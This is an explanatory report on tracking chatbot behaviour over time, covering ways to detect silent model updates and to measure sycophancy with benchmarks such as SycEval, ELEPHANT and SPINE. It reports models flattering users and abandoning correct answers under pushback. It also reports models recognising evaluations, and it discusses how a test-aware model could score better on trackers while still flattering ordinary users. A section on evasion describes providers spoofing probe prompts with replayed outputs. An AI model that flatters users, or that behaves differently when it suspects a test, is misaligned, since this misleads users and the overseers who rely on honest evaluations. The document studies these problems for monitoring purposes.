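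Jain and colleagues recruited a panel, a group of people who take part repeatedly, and paid students $75 each to use a study chatbot for two weeks. More than 500 people filled in the screening survey, 50 agreed to take part and 38 provided usable data. The researchers built the chatbot themselves on OpenAI's API, so it raised no question about automating an app, but it could not show what the real app does.

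A tracker could instead ask panelists to paste the same questions by hand into their own ChatGPT accounts each month. At the $15 an hour that Jain and colleagues paid, 100 people working for 15 minutes would cost $375 per wave, plus recruitment. But panelists drop out, and the app may remember the test questions from the previous wave. Temporary chats would prevent that, but they would also switch off the memory that is the reason for using a panel.

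### Why two accounts can differ on the same day

Memory is the best-documented reason. Jain and colleagues asked two models for personal advice with and without two weeks of each participant's conversation history. With the history included, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 59% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 89% to 91% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats and Wang and colleagues switched memory off, so both measured how the app responds to a new user. Regular users may get more agreement than either study suggests.

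ChatGPT's behavior also depends on account settings, which let users choose a base style and adjust its warmth. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt. A tracker that used the API without that prompt would have missed the change.

A user's subscription can determine which model answers. Kirgis and colleagues used Plus accounts, Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, and Scarso and colleagues used free versions, so three studies of "the app" looked at different products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says that smaller "mini" models take over when a user reaches the usage limit, so a tracker that sends too many questions in one sitting can end up measuring a different model. OpenAI's current alias for ChatGPT's model, "chat-latest", doesn't cover everyone either, because it follows the model served to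 paying customers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to the alias on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on October 7.

Chat apps also change through gradual rollouts and A/B tests on live users. OpenAI says it uses ongoing experiments to adjust how long its reasoning models think. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the thinking time for two of ChatGPT's settings and accidentally did the same for a third, Extended, which people choose to get longer thinking. It restored Extended 25 days later, on February 4, and its release notes describe the January change only in that day's entry.

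A tracker with only a few accounts will usually miss a small experiment. If a provider tries a new version on 5% of accounts chosen at random, the chance that none of three test accounts is included is 0.95³, or about 86%. A tracker would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is included. Wang and colleagues compared three accounts per provider on a test of social bias and found no statistically reliable differences. That is evidence against large differences between accounts, but it can't rule out experiments on a few percent of users.

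A tracker with few accounts may report a change for everybody when only one account has entered an experiment. This mistake is easier to spot if the tracker uses the same accounts in every wave, with the same settings and subscription, and publishes each account's results separately. Asking a dated API snapshot the same questions on the same day also helps. If only one account's answers change, an experiment or a partial rollout is a likely cause. If every account's answers change and the snapshot's don't, the provider has probably changed something in the app.

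## Detecting that a model has changed

To compare accounts with a snapshot in this way, a tracker has to know whether answers have changed by more than chance would explain. The narrowest version of this problem is checking whether a single endpoint, an address at which one company serves one model, still gives the same answers in the same proportions as before. A test for this doesn't have to measure flattery or accuracy, so it can cost very little to run.

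### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering T makes the top token more likely, and at zero the software always picks it.

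Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chips round their arithmetic, which shifts the scores slightly. Two identical requests may also reach different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025 and found that the probabilities fluctuated around stable averages. Some APIs let users fix the temperature or a random seed, but as Abraham and Bucknall note, these settings only reduce variation within a snapshot. They don't guarantee that the provider is still serving it.

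Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. P is the distribution of answers at the earlier date, Q is the distribution now, and the hypothesis being tested is that P = Q. The tracker collects answers from both dates, computes a number that measures how far apart they are, and works out how often chance would produce a number at least that large if nothing had changed. That frequency is the p-value. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and its power is the share of real changes it catches.

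### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar method is to give a model the same test questions on a schedule and track its score. DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips ran in 2025, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a standard set of benchmarks. It ended after 40 days because of its cost.

Benchmark scores are easy to understand, and a large fall in one is a problem in itself, but they discard most of the information in the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that benchmark audits usually run at a temperature of zero and so check only the most likely answer. If a model used to answer "yes" 90% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, a test at zero would get "yes" both times. Two models can also have similar scores but fail in different ways. In one of the paper's comparisons, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both solved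 fewer than 10% of a set of programming problems, but one wrote faulty code and the other wrote gibberish.

Comparing accuracy question by question recovers some of this information. Chauvin and colleagues did this in their benchmark test, averaging the size of the change in accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no correct answers at all. In its standard form it works as follows:

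1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each side, at a temperature of 1 and up to 50 tokens long.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the "Hamming kernel".
4. Average the similarity within the first sample, within the second sample, and between the two.
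5. Compute the distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy: similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them.

Suppose that two answers from the earlier date match at 30% of positions on average, two from the later date match at 28%, and an earlier and a later answer match at 24%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.10. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.10, the tracker can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two dates and recompute the distance each time.

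With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method caught a median of 77.4% of the changes that Gao and colleagues simulated, mainly lower numerical precision and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected, from answers to the Wikipedia prompts, that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code. Training a model on one subject can therefore leave traces in its answers about others, which matters for any method that uses arbitrary questions.

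In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Llama models against Meta's published weights. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave detectably different answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that would alter answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Gao's coauthor Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

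Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has reference weights for ChatGPT or Claude, so a tracker has to use its own saved answers as the reference and can detect only changes made after it started collecting them. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that two models are the same, because the method compares only the answers collected.

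### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return each token with the logarithm of its probability, or logprob, and the logprobs of the next most likely tokens. Logprobs contain much more information than the token alone. If the probability of a word falls from 82% to 61%, a few sampled answers may look the same as before, but the word's logprob will fall from −0.20 to about −0.50.

Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. They send a very short prompt, usually just "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat this N times on each date. If a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. They then average each token's logprob on each date and compute

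S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token i before − average logprob of token i after|

where n is the number of different tokens seen. In words, S is the mean absolute difference between the average logprobs. For three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | −2.10 | −1.60 | 0.50 |
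| C | −3.50 | −3.40 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.90, so S = 0.90 ÷ 3 = 0.30.

Whether 0.30 is a large difference depends on how much the endpoint's responses normally vary, so the tracker uses a permutation test to account for that variation. It pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups, and computes S again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the original. Almost no random splits will reach 0.30 if token A's logprob normally stays within 0.01 of its average, but many will if it normally varies by a whole unit.

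### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare the three methods. They took five open models and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise, in steps from tiny to drastic. They then measured how well each method distinguished the altered versions from the originals, using ten responses per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The score is the AUC, the chance that a test on an altered model gives a higher number than a test on an unaltered one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

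| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the benchmark overlap a good deal, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but logprob tracking is clearly cheaper, by a factor of more than 2,000. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year with logprob tracking.

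The methods differ most in how well they detect small changes. When the researchers deleted weights at random or by size, logprob tracking reliably detected deletions as small as about one weight in a thousand. The benchmark required deletion of one in 16, and Model Equality Testing required half. All three had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes very small adjustments to a model.

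Model Equality Testing does worse on TinyChange than in its inventors' simulations, probably because TinyChange contains so many small alterations. The same group designed TinyChange and logprob tracking. The benchmark's largest model has 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. TinyChange alters only weights, so it has no examples of a new system prompt, filter or router.

### Four months of hourly checks

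In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten companies. Across all endpoints, this added up to 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. They could not use the ordinary permutation test as an alarm because a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 alarms by chance.

The field alarm was far stricter. Each hour, it computed S between two neighboring windows of 24 responses. It reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average for that endpoint. The worked example above, where S was 0.30, would not have set it off, even though the model's most likely token had lost a quarter of its probability. If S had recently averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, then 0.30 would just pass the relative threshold of 0.05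 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.29, but it would still be well below 1.0.

An S of 1.0 means the typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the alarm responds only to large and fairly sudden changes. It would miss a slow rollout. If a provider moved traffic to a new version over ten days and the total shift was 1.5, neighboring windows would differ by only about 0.15. A tracker could catch this by comparing each day with a fixed baseline as well as with the day before. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest CUSUM, an old quality-control method that adds up small deviations until their total becomes significant.

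The alarm found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

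Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often, at roughly 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. Each hosting company runs its own copy of an open model on its own software and can alter either, even though users might expect these models to be the most stable kind because their published weights are fixed.

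The study detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is good but limited evidence that they were stable. At the study's average rate, 6.9 years of observation would have produced about six changes. The result is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 promise not to change dated snapshots, and the one OpenAI endpoint whose full record appears in the paper, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", is a dated snapshot. But the result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year, and the alarm would have missed small changes however often they occurred. The result also doesn't cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI changed several times in the same months.

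No provider confirmed any particular change, so the 37 remain suspected. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

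### Blind spots and evasion

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned logprobs. Chat apps return none, so logprob tracking doesn't work on them.

Even where it works, a test based on "x" can detect only changes that affect the reply to "x". Fine-tuning usually affects that reply because it adjusts weights throughout the model. A filter that blocks certain answers, or a router that redirects only emotional messages, would not. A setting that shortens answers might also go undetected, because it may not change the first token.

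A provider could also evade the test. An hourly message consisting of "x" is easy to recognize, and the provider could answer it with an old model or replay stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, since inconsistencies might show up elsewhere and being caught would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update would. A tracker can make evasion harder by using several private prompts. This barely reduces accuracy, because prompts from about 1.5 to 33 tokens long performed within about one percentage point of each other.

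The only obstruction they document began on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests, and the change may not have been aimed at trackers. At GPT-4.1's prices, asking for 16 tokens instead of one raises the cost of hourly tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. Outside tracking would suffer far more if a provider stopped returning logprobs.

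### Detection without logprobs

The same group has since found a way to do without them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, an ordinary prompt gets the same first token every time, and a small change to the model won't alter it. With a border input, rounding errors decide between the two tokens, so the first token varies when the prompt is repeated. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

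They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change, relative to sampling noise, falls to zero if there is a single top token and grows without limit if two or more are tied.

The B3IT method starts by sending many random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples five of these 50 times each to create a reference. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and measures how far the answers have moved from the reference. Using five prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are evenly tied on each prompt, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a single prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks.

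On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at zero temperature, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above because the models and alterations were different.

In live tests, the researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which rules out most leading commercial models. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Unlike in the earlier study, one of these changes has outside confirmation. Together AI's changelog records that the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29, 2026.

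B3IT needs control over the temperature setting, which chat apps don't offer. It also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token the model wrote was not visible. Many of the strongest models now reason before answering, and cheap detection is harder when providers hide this reasoning.

For a chat app, that leaves methods that compare ordinary answers. Model Equality Testing needs about 250 answers per wave, which would take five hours at the pace Wang and colleagues allowed their software. Anything the app adds to the conversation would also affect the test. If the system prompt includes today's date, for instance, the answers may differ slightly every day even without an update.

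### What users notice first

User complaints have exposed some of the best-documented faults. In August and early September 2025, users reported that Anthropic's Claude had become worse, and the company eventually found three bugs. Its account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes them in unusual detail.

The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company balanced traffic increased the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it peaked at 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Users sent to the wrong server tended to be sent back there, so some had problems for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude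 Code users had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, an update to the code that selects tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The fault could exclude the most likely token, and it was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

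Anthropic's own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

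An alarm like the one in the 189-endpoint study would probably have missed the routing bug. Even if misrouting had stayed at its 16% peak all day, the logprobs of the misrouted requests would have had to differ from normal by more than six units on average to push S above 1.0. A tracker that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service would have had almost nothing to detect, because misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests. Stray Thai characters are obvious in a long answer, even though they rarely appear in any one token. Anthropic has since added an automatic check for them.

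Users try millions of different prompts on every kind of account, far more than any tracker does. They can also find faults outside the model, as they did with Claude Code in spring 2026. But complaints are slow and noisy. In 2025, a month passed between the first bug and the first fix. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

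Complaints are also less likely to reveal sycophancy than other changes. People complain when a chatbot forgets things or writes broken code, but they have less reason to complain when it agrees with them a little more than it did last month. Users did notice the extreme flattery of April 2025, but a milder shift in the same direction might please most of them and go unreported.

### An alarm, then a behavioral test

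Chauvin and colleagues see logprob tracking as a first stage that runs constantly and triggers a fuller investigation when it detects a change. For someone tracking sycophancy, the second stage is a fixed set of questions that measures how the model treats its users. Chishti and colleagues recommend dividing such a set by type of risk and scoring each part. In their small trial, code for databases and logins mostly kept working across Claude versions, but structured data output often broke, and an overall average could have hidden this. A chatbot tracker might score flattery, refusals and factual errors separately for the same reason.

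This design saves money, because hourly logprob checks on 20 endpoints cost less than $3 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while a behavioral test needs many questions and repeated runs. Hourly checks can also usually date a change to within about a day, rather than the month allowed by a monthly round of tests, which makes the change much easier to match with a changelog, a status page or a burst of complaints.

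The behavioral test still has to run before the first alarm to provide a baseline for the new answers. It should also run on a fixed schedule, even without an alarm, and both in the app and through the API. If the alarm sounds but the behavioral scores don't change, the provider may have changed only its hardware or software, or the effect on behavior may be too small for the test to detect.

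## Building a sycophancy series that stays comparable

To follow sycophancy over time, a tracker must reduce hundreds of answers to one number per wave, such as the share of answers that side with a user who is in the wrong. A change in that number is informative only if nothing but the chatbot has changed. The questions, the length of the conversation, the grader and the treatment of unusable answers all affect the score, and any of them can shift over a year or two unless someone keeps them fixed.

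### What the main instruments measure

Instruments for measuring sycophancy differ a lot in what they test. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would change their answers when contradicted. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which looks at how models protect a user's self-image when giving personal advice. *Syco-bench* consists of four short tests. *Spiral-Bench* (Paech) scores long conversations with a simulated user. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people rated finished conversations.

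| Instrument | What the model is shown | What the score counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | an algebra or medical question, then a rebuttal of its answer | changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right |
| ELEPHANT | requests for advice, and Reddit posts whose writers ask if they were in the wrong | emotional validation, hedged language, advice that changes little, accepting the user's premises, and clearing writers whom Reddit users blamed |
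| Syco-bench | a quarrel with a friend, a user's opinion, ideas credited to the user or to someone else, delusional statements | siding with the user, moving toward the user's view, favoring the user's idea, playing along |
| Spiral-Bench | 20 turns with a trusting, suggestible user | risky and protective behaviors |
| Social Sycophancy Scale | any conversation, which raters read afterward | agreement with eight statements about the chatbot, from 1 to 5 |

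Fanous and colleagues put 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then contradicted each answer in eight ways. The mildest rebuttal just stated that the model was wrong, and the strongest added a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation. They argued for a wrong answer when the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. They counted a change in either direction as sycophancy.

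| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.2% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.1% | 18.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 14.4% | 56.7% |

Gemini had the highest total but the lowest rate of harmful changes. Most users would want a chatbot to accept a valid correction, so the right-to-wrong column is the better measure of sycophancy. The total is also a poor basis for a series. A model can move from wrong to right only on questions it first got wrong, so a new version that was simply better at algebra would probably look less sycophantic. A tracker can avoid this by reporting the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandoned.

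Unusable answers can also distort the ranking. Fanous and colleagues excluded replies that were irrelevant or declined to answer. Their published counts imply that only about 3,300 of Gemini's 8,000 rebuttals gave a usable result, compared with about 6,700 for GPT-4o. If a provider made its chatbot more cautious, the set of usable answers would change, which could change the score.

ELEPHANT has the advantage of a human baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared eight models with people who had answered the same 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. They also said the writer was not at fault in 42% of the Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer. The framing measure suits a tracker less well, because a behavior that already appears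 in 90% of answers has little room to increase.

ELEPHANT has also changed. A later version has four dimensions instead of five, and it tests moral judgment with matched pairs that present the same conflict from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs, plus 1,000 single posts for the other dimensions. Two trackers that report an "ELEPHANT score" may therefore have measured different things, so they need to say which version they used.

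Spiral-Bench, from which the Princeton audit took its opening messages, runs 30 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. The result depends on the character the simulated user plays. Claude 4 Sonnet scored poorly on Spiral-Bench but did well with a different set of simulated users in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025).

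Rehani and colleagues began with 30 candidate statements and recruited 877 people across three studies. Each person read one conversation and rated the chatbot in it. The final scale has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. Readers tended to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, so a single average could hide a shift from one to the other. The scale clearly separated chatbots that the researchers had told to flatter the user from those they had told to challenge the user, even when language models did the rating. But most updates would produce a much smaller difference, which the scale might not detect.

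### Why the rankings disagree

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers apply the word to very different behaviors. For example, it notes that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because SycEval (Fanous and colleagues) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT (Cheng and colleagues) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two Mistral models also scored lower than Gemini on ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation.

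Ye and colleagues sort the behaviors by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are open or subtle. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a factual or logical error. Twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and only one covered subtler deference to the user, such as quietly lowering standards. Of the 106 experts the researchers surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts were divided on whether a softer tone or softened criticism counts as sycophancy. Readers will therefore interpret a reported rise in "sycophancy" differently if the tracker doesn't name the behavior.

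Syco-bench's four tests correlate only weakly with one another across models. According to its website, each test may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or some may not measure sycophancy well.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence because it varied the user's pushback while keeping the models and questions the same. Huang and Zhang asked eleven models to judge 240 short moral stories, then replayed each conversation. Some replays added a line in which the user stated the opposite opinion, others added a line in which the user challenged the answer without giving an opinion, and a control replay added nothing. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often verdicts changed than in the control.

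| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly challenges the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the two kinds of pushback gave almost unrelated rankings, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. Different wordings of the same kind gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for challenges. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the correlation between the two kinds rose to 0.65, partly because the models tended to say "no" under pressure.

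A flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback, also doesn't show why they changed. In a separate set of arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and at least 85% of those replies reached the correct conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any work. On long problems, it also changed up to 26% of its answers when the user had not pushed back. A tracker without a no-pushback control would count those changes as sycophancy.

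A tracker is better off with a few separate series than with one overall score. One series might count correct answers that the model abandons after a mild challenge, and another might count the times it tells Reddit posters who were in the wrong that they did nothing wrong. Each series needs fixed wording, a fixed answer format and a suitable control. For the Reddit series, the control could be posts whose writers were in the right.

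### When the judge changes

Most of these instruments use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Fanous and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Cheng and colleagues. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, which they also tested, and they warn that this may have biased that model's score. If a tracker reaches its judge through an alias, the provider can replace the judge without notice, just as it can replace the chatbot.

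Even a small change in the judge can look like a change in the chatbot. Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers are sycophantic, and that the judge catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The reported rate is

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%.

If an updated judge catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the reported rate becomes 55%, a rise of five points with no change in the chatbot. Even a judge that stays the same makes real changes look smaller if it is imperfect. With the original judge, a true rise of five points appears as only 3.5, and a tracker needs about twice as many answers to detect it as with an error-free judge.

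A tracker can keep its judge model fixed by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own hardware with the same software and settings each time. A dated snapshot from a provider is a weaker substitute because the provider will eventually retire it. An open-weight judge may make more mistakes than the best commercial model, but for a series it matters more that the mistakes stay the same.

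**A regraded archive.** The people running a tracker will eventually want a better judge. They can then regrade every stored answer with it and recalculate the whole series. They can also regrade a fixed sample of old answers in every wave, which should give the same scores each time.

An anchor model is an open-weight chatbot that the tracker runs itself and tests alongside the commercial ones. Its weights never change, so its score should stay flat apart from chance. If its score rises with the others, the cause is probably a change in the questions, software or judge. The tracker should not rent its anchor from a hosting company, because those companies often change how they run open models.

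OpenAI has the same problem with its own tests, and warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its graders, data and policies change. When it updated some of its alignment tests that September, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Having results for the same model on both the old and new tests lets readers separate a change in the test from a change in the model.

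**Human checks** are necessary because a frozen judge can become less accurate if chatbots start to flatter in ways it doesn't recognize. Cheng and colleagues had three people label 150 answers for each behavior, and the judge matched the majority at least 83% of the time. Fanous and colleagues used 20 human labels per subject, and even a perfect match on 20 answers would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Tang and colleagues found 88% agreement on 100 replies, which are too few to reliably detect a five-point drop in agreement.

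Human checks don't have to cost much. Rehani and colleagues paid people £1.80 to read and rate one conversation. At that rate, three readers for each of 100 conversations would cost about £540 plus recruitment fees.

### When the questions wear out

Many test questions are already public, including Reddit posts with the community's verdicts attached. If a provider trains on them, its model may learn the expected answers without becoming less sycophantic toward real users. A tracker can keep its questions private, but the provider still receives every question the tracker sends.

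Replacing questions gradually limits the damage from leaks. A tracker with 600 questions could replace 30 each month, running the new ones alongside the old for a few waves to measure any difference in difficulty. It could also keep a reserve of similar questions that it has never sent to a provider. If the chatbot does much better on the regular questions than on a sample from the reserve, and the anchor model doesn't, the regular questions have probably leaked.

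Models can also recognize questions as tests even if they have never seen them before. During a test for political sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed that it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The evaluators themselves called that test somewhat clumsy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in September's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that the September model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it.

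A tracker could report an improvement that users never see if a model flatters less when it suspects a test, though these findings don't show that it does. Suppose a chatbot gives sycophantic answers 50% of the time in ordinary conversations and 30% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 10% of the tracker's questions, its score is 48%. If the next version recognizes 40% of them, the score falls to 42%, even though ordinary users still get sycophantic answers 50% of the time.

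Outside trackers have no direct way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for this recognition in the model's written reasoning and calls it "verbalized metagaming", but warns that such thoughts may not stay visible there. Outsiders often can't read the reasoning. They can make recognition less likely by using messages from real users, with permission, and by avoiding giveaways such as a required answer format. They could also ask some questions in both a natural and an obviously artificial form. If the gap between the two scores grows, the model may be getting better at spotting the artificial ones.

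Finally, questions become saturated when nearly every answer gets the same score. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason. In the SPINE test of Tang and colleagues, a simulated user argues for a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns, and a model "collapses" if it asserts the belief as its own. This test has the same problem at both ends of the scale.

| Model and type of question | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
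| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false premises | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false premises | 25% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotypes | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test on stereotypes could not show any improvement in GPT-5.6 Terra, and a 25-turn test on false premises could hardly show any decline in Gemini. Recording the turn at which each conversation collapses solves much of this problem, because the same conversations then give a score for every length. The tracker must keep the maximum length fixed. It should also freeze the model that plays the user, because Tang and colleagues found that the collapse rate depends on how capable and adaptable that model is. When results on some questions approach 0% or 100%, the tracker can add harder or easier questions, with an overlap as before.

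A sycophancy series shouldn't drop every question on which the model seems certain. Huang and Zhang found that pushback had several times more effect on stories where the model's own answers were already divided. But stories on which a model always gave the same answer were so much more common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions swayed most.

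### How many answers a weekly wave needs

Suppose that a tracker tests one chatbot every week with Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, and that the chatbot currently clears the writer half the time. The tracker wants to know whether that share has changed since the previous week. It accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% (the significance level) and wants 80% power for a change of a given size. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of independent answers that it needs in each wave is about

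n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

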